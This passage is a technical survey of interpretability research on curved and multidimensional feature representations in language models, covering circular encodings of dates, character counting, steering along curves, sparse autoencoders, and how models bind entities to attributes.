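Engels and colleagues looked for such shapes without choosing the concepts in advance. They started from sparse autoencoders trained on GPT-2 and Mistral 7B. An autoencoder tends to represent a circle with many directions that point to different parts of it. Two directions at right angles would be enough to rebuild the circle, but both would have to be active for most points, which the sparsity penalty discourages. Neighbouring directions around the circle are similar, so linking all pairs above a chosen cosine similarity joins the whole circle into one cluster, even though opposite points have a similarity of −1.

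For each cluster, the researchers rebuilt the activations from its directions alone and plotted the result with PCA. In GPT-2, the weekdays, the months and the years of the twentieth century each appeared in order around a circle. Mistral 7B had circles for weekdays and months. The circle usually appeared in the second and third components because the first measured how strongly the cluster was active, so the full shape is closer to a cone.

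A two-dimensional cluster could represent two ordinary, separate concepts. Engels and colleagues call a feature *reducible* if some rotation and shift of its axes splits it into two parts that are either statistically independent or never active together. Latitude and longitude might be independent parts, while dog breeds might be parts that exclude each other, since usually only one is present. The coordinates of a month fit neither description. If the first coordinate is 0.87, the second must be 0.5 or −0.5, so the two are not independent, and both are nonzero for most months, so they are often active together.

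Real activations are noisy, so the test uses two graded measures. The first is the least information that one coordinate gives about the other under any rotation. For weekdays in GPT-2, this was 0.95 bits, where 0 would mean the coordinates were independent. The second is the largest share of points that fit in a narrow band around a line, which is high when one part is usually switched off. For weekdays, this was 48%. Among 1,000 clusters, weekdays ranked 9th on the two measures combined, years 15th and months 28th.

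Engels and colleagues could not explain why they found so few clear examples. Their clustering may have missed some, others may need more than two dimensions, or such features may be rare.

### What the model does with the circle

Engels and colleagues tested whether models use the circles by giving them prompts such as "Two days from Monday is" and "Four months from January is". Llama 3 8B solved 143 of 144 month problems and 29 of 49 weekday problems, and Mistral 7B solved 125 month problems and 31 weekday problems. GPT-2 has the circles too but solved only 10 and 8, so a model can have the circles without being able to calculate with them.

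In the two larger models, the researchers trained a linear probe to place each day or month at its point on a circle. They then moved an activation to another day's point and set everything outside the circle's plane to its average over all the prompts. In early layers, this changed the answer almost as much as replacing the whole activation. The circle therefore contains nearly all the information about the day that later layers use. The effect disappeared around layers 15 to 17 of Mistral, by which point the model had copied the day to the last token.

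The autoencoder's plane worked nearly as well as the trained probe's. At layer 8 of Mistral, an edit in the autoencoder's plane put the new answer 2.01 logits ahead of the old one on average, compared with 2.58 for the probe's. When the researchers used the layer 8 planes at layer 6, the autoencoder's still gave a lead of 2.32 logits, while the probe's had no useful effect. Tests with points inside and outside the circle suggested that Mistral determines the day from the angle. Phrases for very early or very late on a day lay slightly towards the previous or next day, so positions between the seven points also have meaning.

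Feucht, Haklay and colleagues (2026), in *Arithmetic in the Wild*, found that Llama 3.1 8B uses ordinary addition to work out the month six months after August. It computes 6 + 8 = 14 and then converts 14 to February, rather than rotating the point for August halfway round the circle of months.

As evidence, the researchers swapped activations between tasks. When they copied a small subspace at layer 18 from the prompt "6+8=" into a question about months, the model often answered "February". Copying in the other direction, from the question about August into an unrelated sum, made the model output 14, or sometimes 114. Sums of 9 and 21 stayed distinct at this layer, although both correspond to September. Even when the model got "twenty months after October" wrong, swaps often produced the correct sum, 30. The model seems to have difficulty converting the sum to a month in such questions.

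The sum lies on circles that repeat every 2, 5 and 10 numbers instead of every 12. On the circle for 10, the numbers 4 and 14 are at the same point because they have the same last digit. Using probes trained only on ordinary addition, the researchers could steer the answers about months, weekdays and hours, though they had to amplify the edit tenfold. A group of 28 neurons, about 0.2% of those in the layer's feedforward network, does the addition for all these tasks.

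The two studies are compatible because they concern different tokens. At the word "August", later layers read the month from the circle of months. At the last token, where the model does the addition, Feucht and colleagues couldn't reliably find a circle for the answer until layers 22 to 25. So the shape of a representation shows what information is easy to read, but not which calculation the model performs with it.

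### Why text produces circles

Word embeddings also arrange the months in a circle. These embeddings approximately factor a table of how much more often each pair of words co-occurs than expected by chance. Karkada and colleagues observed that the entry for two months depends mainly on the time between them, so January and February have about the same entry as June and July.

This symmetry is enough to derive the circle. Number the months, and let *C*(*d*) be the entry for two months that are *d* apart, which is the same whether *d* counts forwards or backwards. Now take the list of values cos(30° × *j*) for every month *j*, and multiply it by the table's row for month *i*. Writing *j* as *i* + *d*, each term becomes

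*C*(*d*) cos(30°*i* + 30°*d*) = *C*(*d*) [cos(30°*i*) cos(30°*d*) − sin(30°*i*) sin(30°*d*)].

The sine parts for *d* and −*d* cancel. The total is cos(30°*i*) multiplied by the sum of *C*(*d*) cos(30°*d*), which is the same for every month. The cosine is therefore one of the table's patterns, and that sum is its strength. The same argument works for the sine, with the same strength. Embeddings learn the table's strongest patterns as their coordinates, so each month gets one coordinate proportional to the cosine and another proportional to the sine, which place it on a circle.

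Suppose the table has four seasons, and each season's entry is 1 with itself, 0.2 with each neighbouring season and −0.6 with the opposite one. For winter, spring, summer and autumn, the cosine pattern is (1, 0, −1, 0), and its strength is 1 + 0.6 = 1.6. Scaling this pattern and the matching sine pattern to length 1 and multiplying by √1.6 puts winter at (0.89, 0), spring at (0, 0.89), summer at (−0.89, 0) and autumn at (0, −0.89). All four seasons also have a third coordinate of 0.45. The dot product of winter and summer is then −0.8 + 0.2 = −0.6, which matches the table.

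With more than a few points, faster waves appear too, and these go round twice a year, three times a year and so on. Karkada and colleagues found that the association between dates falls off roughly exponentially with the time between them. For a large number of evenly spaced dates, the amplitude of the wave that repeats *n* times a year is then, apart from a common scale,

*a*ₙ = √(2σ / (1 + σ²π²*n*²)),

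where σ is the time, in half-years, over which the association falls by a factor of *e*. If that time is three months, σ is 0.5, and the first three amplitudes are 0.54, 0.30 and 0.21. The slowest wave accounts for 54% of the variance, so a plot of the top two components shows a circle. Adding a third component bends it into a saddle shape like a crisp.

The predicted curves closely matched embeddings trained on Wikipedia and activations in Gemma 2 2B, although the predicted overall scale was usually wrong. Some departures from the predictions have clear causes. "May" was out of place in the word embeddings because it is also a verb, but in Gemma it moved towards the circle when the prompt made clear that it was a month. The years of the two world wars formed kinks in the curve for historical years because so many Wikipedia articles discuss them.

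The months form a circle even without data on how often they occur together. Karkada and colleagues set every month–month entry in the co-occurrence table to the value expected by chance, which has the same effect on the table as removing the sentences where two months co-occur. With a vocabulary of 25,000 words and 1,000 dimensions, the months still formed a circle in the right order. Seasonal words such as "ski" and "beach" occur more often near some months than others. Ten strongly seasonal words were enough to recover the months' order, but the number words from "one" to "seventeen" were not. For a similar reason, analogies still work when their own word pairs are deleted.

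### Reading dates and places

Wes Gurnee and Max Tegmark found in 2023 that linear probes can read the dates of events and the latitude and longitude of places from a language model's activations. Karkada and colleagues showed that a probe can also read such coordinates from curves, so the 2023 results do not necessarily mean that the model contains a straight timeline or a flat map.

A probe computes a weighted sum, and a weighted sum of waves can approximate a straight line. If *x* runs from −1 to 1, then

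*x* = (2/π) [sin(π*x*) − ½ sin(2π*x*) + ⅓ sin(3π*x*) − …].

The first wave accounts for 61% of the variance in *x*, the first three for 83% and the first ten for 94%. The remaining error is roughly inversely proportional to the number of waves. Years don't wrap around as months do, so their curve is open and its waves have slightly different frequencies. A probe can still read the date in the same way.

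The argument extends to maps if how often two places appear together in text depends on the distance between them. For the 48 contiguous US states, a model based only on distance predicted patterns that vary slowly across the country, and similar patterns appeared in word embeddings, a text-embedding model and Gemma 2 2B. An accurate probe for longitude therefore shows that longitude can be read linearly, but the places may still lie on a curved sheet.

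### Counting characters along a curve

A count is another quantity that could be represented along a straight line. *When Models Manipulate Manifolds* (Gurnee, Ameisen and colleagues, 2026) studied how Claude 3.5 Haiku decides where to break lines in fixed-width text, such as old emails and court rulings. The model receives tokens without their lengths. It has to count the characters in the current line, infer the maximum width from earlier lines and check whether the next word fits.

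After the first layers, a linear probe predicted the character count with an *R*² of 0.985. But the average activations for counts from 1 to 150 formed a twisting curve, and six dimensions captured 95% of their variance. The model thus uses far fewer than 150 dimensions to represent the count, but more than the single dimension that the probe's success might suggest.

One reason for the curve is that it can keep 150 counts clearly separated with vectors of similar length. On a straight line, either the high counts would need very long vectors or the gaps between neighbours would be very small. Fitting the curve into six dimensions has a side effect that Gurnee and colleagues call ringing. As two counts get further apart, the cosine similarity between their vectors falls below zero, then rises above zero again. Approximating a sharp peak with only a few low-frequency waves produces the same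 effect.

The extra dimensions also let the model compare two counts. In a simplified version, a count of *i* characters is a point at an angle of 2*i* degrees, and a line width of *k* is a point at 2*k* degrees. If an attention head rotates the count by 16 degrees, its dot product with the width is cos(2(*k* − *i*)° − 16°), which is highest when exactly 8 characters remain. The dot product is the same for 42 characters out of 50 as for 92 out of 100. On a single axis, it would be proportional to the count times the width, so a half-full line of width 100 would score higher (50 × 100 = 5,000) than a nearly full line of width 50 (42 × 50 = 2,100).

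Gurnee and colleagues found attention heads that perform this rotation. Before it, the cosine similarity between the probe vectors for counts and for widths was at most about 0.25. After one head's rotation, the similarity was close to 1 when the width was slightly larger than the count. A single head gives similar outputs for some different distances, such as 5 and 17 characters remaining, so the model combines several heads with different offsets.

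Late in the network, the model represents the number of characters left on the line and the length of the next word in subspaces nearly at right angles, with only moderate curvature, so a linear readout can subtract one from the other. In the study's main example, 8 characters remain and the next word is "aluminum", which needs 10 with its space and full stop, so the difference is −2 and the model starts a new line. On real text, a flat boundary based on this arrangement ranked a random line break above a random non-break 91% of the time.

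In the first layer, the output of each important attention head lies almost along a line, and these outputs add up to form the curve. Five of these heads predict the count with an *R*² of 0.93, and heads in the next layer refine this estimate.

Two kinds of edit support this account. Removing the six-dimensional subspace substantially worsened the model's predictions only where the next token was a line break. Replacing the average activation for one count with that for another, within the same subspace, changed whether the model broke the line. Some of the counting heads also respond to "@@", a marker used in lists of code changes. The researchers predicted that inserting it into ordinary prose would cause an error, and it did disrupt the line breaks.

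### Steering along a curve

If a concept lies on a curve, adding a fixed vector can move the activation off it. When the months are evenly spaced around a circle of radius 1, the midpoint of the straight line from January to April is (0.5, 0.5), which is only 0.71 from the centre. The midpoint between January and July is the centre itself, which is equally far from every month.

Sarfati, Bigelow and colleagues (2026), in *The Shape of Beliefs*, measured the effects of such shortcuts. They gave Llama 3.2 1B long lists of random numbers drawn from a bell curve, and after about 100 numbers its predictions for the next one matched the distribution. With the standard deviation fixed at 100, the activations for averages from 300 to 700 formed a smooth curve. The researchers then tried to shift the average of the model's predictions from 300 to 500. Moving the activations in a straight line towards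 those for 700 shifted the average but also made the predictions much more spread out. When the researchers instead followed a path through the intermediate activations, the standard deviation stayed much closer to 100.

The directions for reading the average also changed along the curve. A probe trained to separate averages of 300 and 350 worked on nearby pairs but became less accurate on pairs further away. Truth probes have the same problem when reused in a different context, but here the context is the value of the concept itself.

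Sarfati and colleagues studied an artificial task in which they knew every correct answer. Steering with a series of local probes kept the spread stable only between about 300 and 500. In *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?* (2026), Bhalla, Fel and colleagues used a larger model, Llama 3.1 8B. They moved activations between the averages for neighbouring values, such as Wednesday and Thursday, and the probabilities of the answers changed smoothly. Goodfire's *The Neural Geometry Series* (2026) also reports that steering along curves changes behaviour more cleanly than adding a fixed vector. However, researchers have to know the curve before they can use these methods, whereas a difference in means needs only two sets of examples.

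### How sparse autoencoders divide a curve

Bhalla and colleagues distinguish three ways the latents of a sparse autoencoder can represent a curve. In *compact capture*, a few latents span the subspace that contains the curve, and their strengths together give the position on it. In *shattering*, each latent covers its own stretch of the curve, as if each month had its own latent. In *dilution*, many latents cover overlapping stretches, and no small group accounts for the whole curve.

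In *Can SAEs Capture Neural Geometry?*, Goodfire first trained autoencoders on artificial activations built from 48 known shapes, including circles, spheres and spirals. The autoencoders captured the shapes best with about four active latents. Allowing very few shattered the shapes, and allowing many diluted them. Goodfire then trained five types of autoencoder on Llama 3.1 8B, which usually diluted the shapes, using many more latents to rebuild a curve than the curve has dimensions. On the temperature curve, for example, a latent at one end was labelled as cold weather and a latent at the other as extreme heat. Both labels are reasonable, but neither shows that the two latents belong to one scale.

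Dilution also complicates the search for circles. Bhalla and colleagues found that the cosine similarity between latents' directions, which Engels and colleagues had used for clustering, poorly predicted which latents belong to the same curve. Statistics on which latents tend to be active together, or tend not to be, worked better. Using these, they recovered known curves for temperature and colour and found a new one for the degree of measurement error in scientific text. That Engels and colleagues found few circles is therefore weak evidence that such shapes are rare.

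Another approach is to make groups of directions the basic unit from the start. *Structuring Sparsity* (2026) introduces block-sparse featurizers, which divide their directions into blocks and keep only the few strongest blocks for each input. *A Deeper Analysis of Block-Sparse Featurizers* (2026) describes a version in which a block's strength is the length of the activation's projection onto the block's subspace. Suppose the activation for February is (0.87, 0.5, 0.1, 0), and the first two coordinates form one block and the last two another. The blocks have strengths of 1.0 and 0.1, so keeping the stronger one gives (0.87, 0.5, 0, 0) and preserves the month. An ordinary method that kept only the largest coordinate would give (0.87, 0, 0, 0), the same result as for December.

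In tests on vision models, block-sparse featurizers described the activations more compactly than methods based on single directions, even after counting the length of the description itself. Fel, Kowal and Byun report in *Uncovering Neural Geometry in Vision Models With Block-Sparse Featurizers* that blocks in the image model DINOv3 could use up to 16 dimensions but typically used two to four. In InceptionV1, one block represented the orientation of curved lines. Part of it repeated every 360 degrees and another part every 180 degrees, like the slow and fast waves in the embeddings of months. Earlier researchers had described the same information as separate neurons for each orientation.

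Fel and colleagues conclude that most concepts in these vision models have several dimensions. But a method that looks for blocks may also group one-dimensional concepts that often occur together, such as a hat's colour and size. Counting a block's dimensions doesn't rule this out, so the test for independent parts is still useful. The researchers also don't expect blocks to suit every kind of network.

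### Whether curves refute the linear picture

A circle lies in a plane, so two dot products are enough to read a position on it. Engels and colleagues accept that their circles are linear in this sense, but they reject the stronger claim that every feature is a single direction. They keep the idea of superposition and propose that an activation is a sum of many small pieces, each in its own low-dimensional subspace.

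One could still describe the months with two ordinary concepts, one running from summer to winter and the other from autumn to spring. A probe can read a direction for each. But if the model uses the angle, the effect of adding a vector along one direction depends on the month's position along the other. Adding (0, 1) to January moves it later in the year, to (1, 1), which is at 45 degrees, between February and March. Adding the same vector to July moves it earlier, to (−1, 1), which is at 135 degrees, between May and June.

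Twelve independent directions, one per month, would avoid this problem but lose the order. All the months would be 1.41 apart, while on the circle January is 0.52 from February and 2 from July. The plane uses two dimensions instead of twelve and keeps neighboring months close together, so a shared subspace is the better compression for this concept.

*Recurrent Neural Networks Learn to Store and Generate Sequences using Non-Linear Representations* (Csordás, Potts and colleagues, 2024) describes a code based on magnitude, which departs further from the linear picture. Csordás and colleagues trained recurrent networks with gated units to memorise a sequence of tokens and repeat it. The smallest networks, with 48 or 64 units, distinguished positions in the sequence by the scale of the stored vectors instead of their directions. The number 725 similarly holds three digits on one axis, and reading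 the 2 requires first removing the 700. No projection isolates the middle digit, because every direction mixes all the layers of the code, which Csordás and colleagues compare to the layers of an onion.

The onion is a counterexample to the claim that networks always use linear subspaces, but it comes from very small networks trained on a simple task. Networks with 128 or more units learned a separate linear subspace for each position, although their behaviour was also compatible with onion-like mechanisms. Researchers usually test what a network uses by editing only linear subspaces, so they could miss an onion-like code in a larger model.

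## Which property belongs to which thing, from 2023

Suppose a network gives red, blue, square and circle one fixed direction each, and represents a scene as the sum of the directions for everything in it. A red square beside a blue circle then produces the same activation as a red circle beside a blue square, because both sums contain the same four vectors. *Relational Composition in Neural Networks* (Wattenberg and Viégas, 2024) illustrates the problem with a duck perched on a capybara and a capybara perched on a duck. The problem arises because the directions are reusable. The network adds the same direction for red whichever object is red, so that direction carries no information about which object it describes.

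Psychologists call this the binding problem. In 1988, Jerry Fodor and Zenon Pylyshyn argued that neural networks are inherently limited in representing who does what to whom. Paul Smolensky answered in 1990 with a method that multiplies vectors before adding them.

### Multiplying before adding

Smolensky's *tensor product* treats each part of a scene as a filler in a role. Let the fillers be the colours, with red at (1, 0) and blue at (0, 1), and let the roles be the shapes, with square at (1, 1) and circle at (1, −1). Plain addition gives (3, 1) for both scenes. To bind a colour to a shape, multiply every number in the colour's vector by every number in the shape's:

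| | square | circle |
|---|---|---|
| red | (1, 1, 0, 0) | (1, −1, 0, 0) |
| blue | (0, 0, 1, 1) | (0, 0, 1, −1) |

The red square and blue circle now add up to (1, 1, 1, −1), and the red circle and blue square add up to (1, −1, 1, 1). Taking the dot product of each half of the total with (0.5, 0.5) gives the square's colour. The result is (1, 0) for the first scene, which is red, and (0, 1) for the second, which is blue.

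The drawback is that "red" no longer has a single direction. The step from red to blue is (−1, −1, 1, 1) for squares and (−1, 1, 1, −1) for circles, so the abstraction score for colour is 0. In general, the score equals the cosine similarity between the two role vectors. If the role vector for circle were (1, 0) instead, the score would be 0.71.

The two steps are still related. Flipping the sign of the second and fourth numbers turns any colour's vector for squares into its vector for circles. This linear map also works for colours that weren't used to find it. If green is (1, 1), its vector for squares is (1, 1, 1, 1), and the map correctly gives (1, −1, 1, −1) for circles. If every combination had its own axis, a map found using only red and blue would not predict green's vector for circles.

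Tensor products are large, since a filler of 1,000 numbers and a role of 10 give a product of 10,000. Later methods compress the product or replace it. *Representing Objects, Relations, and Sequences* (2015), for example, binds a vector by multiplying it by a fixed matrix, and the result has only as many numbers as the original vector.

### Binding vectors

A transformer keeps a separate activation for each token, so it could attach matching tags to words that belong together. Feng and Steinhardt (2023), in *How do Language Models Bind Entities in Context?*, tested this with short texts in which Alice lives in the capital of France and Bob lives in the capital of Thailand, followed by a question about which city Bob lives in. They proposed that the activation for each name or country is the sum of a vector for the word and a *binding vector* that depends only on which pair the word belongs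 to.

They estimated the difference between the two pairs' binding vectors by averaging over 500 texts, so that the particular names and countries cancelled out. Adding this difference to the first country's activation and subtracting it from the second's should make the model swap its answers. Doing the same to the names as well should swap them back. In LLaMA 30B, that is what happened:

| Binding vectors swapped | Correct about the first person | Correct about the second person |
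|---|---|---|
| none | 99% | 100% |
| countries | 0% | 3% |
| names | 0% | 1% |
| both | 97% | 99% |

Random vectors of the same length had almost no effect. The binding vectors also worked across tasks. With three pairs, where guessing gives 33%, the researchers replaced the binding vectors with ones from other tasks. Accuracy was 80% with vectors from sentences about people's favourite foods and 71% with vectors from sentences about coloured shapes, compared with 88% with the task's own vectors.

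Binding vectors are thus highly reusable directions, but they don't represent any property of the words they mark. They also leave the words' own directions intact, since the step from "France" to "Thailand" is the same regardless of who lives in each country. Binding vectors work only while the tokens stay separate. If a model added one binding vector to "red" and "square" and another to "blue" and "circle", then summed the results, the total would be the same as for a red circle and a blue square.

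Feng and Steinhardt found that, in a multiple-choice task, Tulu 13B combined each answer's letter and text directly in the activations at the end of the answer instead of linking them with such tags.

### Facts by order of mention

The tags seem to encode the order in which a text introduces things. *Representational Analysis of Binding in Language Models* (2024) describes a small subspace that holds this order, and moving a word's activation along it changes which attribute the model reports. Feng and Steinhardt had found that changing the words' apparent positions in the text barely affected the answers. The two results are compatible if earlier layers have already written the order into the activations. According to *The Dual Mechanisms of Spatial Variable Binding in Vision-Language Models* (2026), language models form this information at the relevant words in intermediate layers and later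 transfer it to the final token, where they produce the answer.

Zhou (2026), in *The Geometry of Contextual Relations*, studied how the activation at that final token changes when the context is "Alice eats the apple. Bob eats the pear" and the question switches from what Alice eats to what Bob eats. Swapping the order of the two facts should leave this change the same if the model represents the question by the person's name, and reverse it if the model represents the question by the order of the facts.

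It reversed in all 14 models tested. Zhou averaged the change over many texts to get an *ordinal vector*, which points from the first fact to the second. Zhou then tested lists of four facts about new people and foods, adding an ordinal vector to the activation for a question about one fact and checking whether the model gave the answer for another fact.

| | Qwen2.5 7B | Gemma 3 4B | Llama 3.1 8B |
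|---|---|---|---|
| cosine similarity of the change to the ordinal vector, with new names | 0.93 | 0.88 | 0.92 |
| cosine similarity of the ordinal vectors for the two orders of the facts | −0.93 | −0.82 | −0.85 |
| intended answer after adding the ordinal vector | 84.1% | 53.9% | 36.2% |
| intended answer after adding the list's own change | 96.9% | 96.4% | 91.9% |

Random directions of the same length produced the intended answer at most 0.01% of the time. The gap between the last two rows is large for Gemma and Llama, so much of what selects a fact in those models is specific to the list. The shared vector also works only in some layers. In Gemma, its success rate in a related test fell from 44.3% in one layer to zero in the next.

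The models index each person by the position of their fact in the list rather than the position of their name. In "Alice and Bob eat the apple. Carol eats the pear", Carol is the third person but belongs to the second fact. In at least 96% of cases, activations for questions about such people were closer to the average for the fact's position than to the average for the name's position. This indexing appears early in training. In OLMo 2 7B, the change still followed the person's name after 5 billion tokens, but followed the order of the facts by 42 billion, when the model could answer only half the questions.

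Order becomes less reliable in long lists. In *Mixing Mechanisms*, Gur-Arieh, Geva and Geiger (2025) gave models lists of 20 groups of words, such as a person and a favourite drink. They copied the final token's activation from one list into another, choosing the lists so that different ways of finding the answer would produce different words. In Gemma 2 2B, order alone controlled the answer near the start and end of the list, but explained only about 20% of answers in the middle. Many of the other answers came from nearby groups, as if the activation encoded the position only roughly. Zhou found that the activations for later facts lie closer together than those for the first few, which may explain this imprecision.

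Models compensate by looking for the group that contains the word in the question, or by using a pointer to the answer word itself. Gur-Arieh and colleagues combined both with a blurred version of order, and the combination matched the model's answer probabilities with a similarity of 0.95, where 1 is perfect. Blurred order alone scored between 0.69 and 0.84, so order still accounts for much of the match. Exact order alone scored 0.44, less than the 0.50 for treating every group as equally likely.

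A binding can also change partway through a text, for example when an object is moved from one box to another. In *A retrieval conditioned rebinding circuit for dynamic entity tracking*, Oh and Demberg (2026) traced such updates to a small group of attention heads. In Gemma models, the binding information appears in both the query and key vectors that determine attention, while in Llama models it is mainly in the keys.

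### Fillers and roles in one activation

A model that summarises a whole sentence in one activation can't rely on separate tokens. *A Unifying Perspective on Language Model Representations* proposes that such activations are tensor products passed through a linear map. The study used sentences such as "the actor will see the chef", built from 77 occupations and five verbs. The researchers learned a vector for each word and each role (subject, verb and object), then tried to reconstruct the models' activations from those vectors.

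The reconstructions explained over 90% of the variance in three text-embedding models. In three language models, including Qwen3 8B, they explained over 60% of the variance at the full stop. The researchers also tested small recurrent networks that copy or reverse lists of six numbers. When they replaced a network's summary of a list with a reconstruction of that summary, the output was still correct 99.97% of the time.

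If this account is right, several methods work for the same reason. Changing the subject from "actor" to "linguist" changes only one product, so the embedding changes by the same vector whatever the verb and object are. This produces parallelograms like those of word vectors. A linear probe for the subject undoes the multiplication for that role, as (0.5, 0.5) did for the square. A sparse autoencoder could have one latent for "actor as subject" and another for "actor as object".

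The researchers built probes and autoencoders from the learned vectors without separate training, and these performed about as well as trained ones. The researchers also used the vectors to calculate the effect of replacing one subject with another inside three language models. These edits changed the models' answers almost exactly as copying activations from another prompt did.

### Are the directions for different roles related?

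On this account, "actor" has one direction as a subject and another as an object, and a linear map turns the first into the second. The same map should work for "chef" and "linguist". A direction learned from subjects then works for objects only after the map is applied.

Suppose each token's activation contains the current word's vector plus a transformed copy of the previous word's. Wattenberg and Viégas point out that researchers who don't know the transformation would count one concept twice, and they call the duplicates *echo* features. A probe for toxic language could work well using either word's direction, but if the model's next word depends mainly on the other direction, steering along the probe's direction might do little. Wattenberg and Viégas suggest looking for a single linear map that pairs up many such duplicates.

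A linear map that fits well is weak evidence for a shared map when the vectors have more dimensions than there are words. If the vectors for 80 words as subjects are linearly independent, some linear map can send them to any other 80 vectors. The good reconstructions of sentences have this weakness. In the editing experiments, each word's vector had 128 numbers but there were only 82 words, so the formula could have given every word an unrelated direction in each role. A more demanding test leaves some pairs of fillers and roles out of training. In an exploratory experiment of this kind, the reconstructions also worked for the missing pairs, which is better evidence for a shared map.

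In *Cell-Based Representation of Relational Binding in Language Models*, Dai, Heinzerling and Inui (2026) used texts that give several facts about each person, such as where they were born and where they live. In Llama 3 8B and Qwen3 8B, the activations for the answers formed a grid, with the order of the people along one direction and the order of the relations along another. Pushing activations along these directions disrupted the models' answers, while pushing them along random directions had little effect.

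Directions fitted on one topic, such as cities, worked unevenly on others. Adding a vector to shift the activations from one topic to another improved the fit, which Dai and colleagues take as evidence of a consistent structure. But they calculated a separate vector for each cell of the grid, and moving each cell's average to the right place guarantees much of the improvement. A single vector that worked for every cell would be stronger evidence.

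Other results suggest that role information can be weak or take a different form. Denning, Guo and colleagues (2025), in *Do Large Language Models know who did what to whom?*, found little evidence of it in any subset of hidden units in four language models, although some attention heads captured it reliably. Their search might miss a direction that combines small contributions from many units. Wattenberg and Viégas also describe some support for tensor products from recurrent networks, but largely negative results from CLIP, a model that matches images with captions.

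Training data may determine whether a network learns to use words in new roles. In *What drives the emergence of symbolic mechanisms in large language models?*, Li and Webb (2026) trained small networks on lists of arbitrary tokens that paired each "entity" with an "attribute" the network had to recall. Swapping the binding vectors reversed the network's answer every time when any token could fill either role during training, but in 44% of cases when each token had only one role. A network without attention also learned binding vectors, so they don't depend on the transformer's design.

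In a related task, the networks had to continue patterns such as ABA or ABB with new tokens. Networks trained with each token always in the same role still solved new problems of the same kind almost perfectly, but swapping the vectors for the two roles barely changed their answers. These networks could succeed by memorising each token's role, so a network can answer correctly without representing roles separately from the things that fill them.
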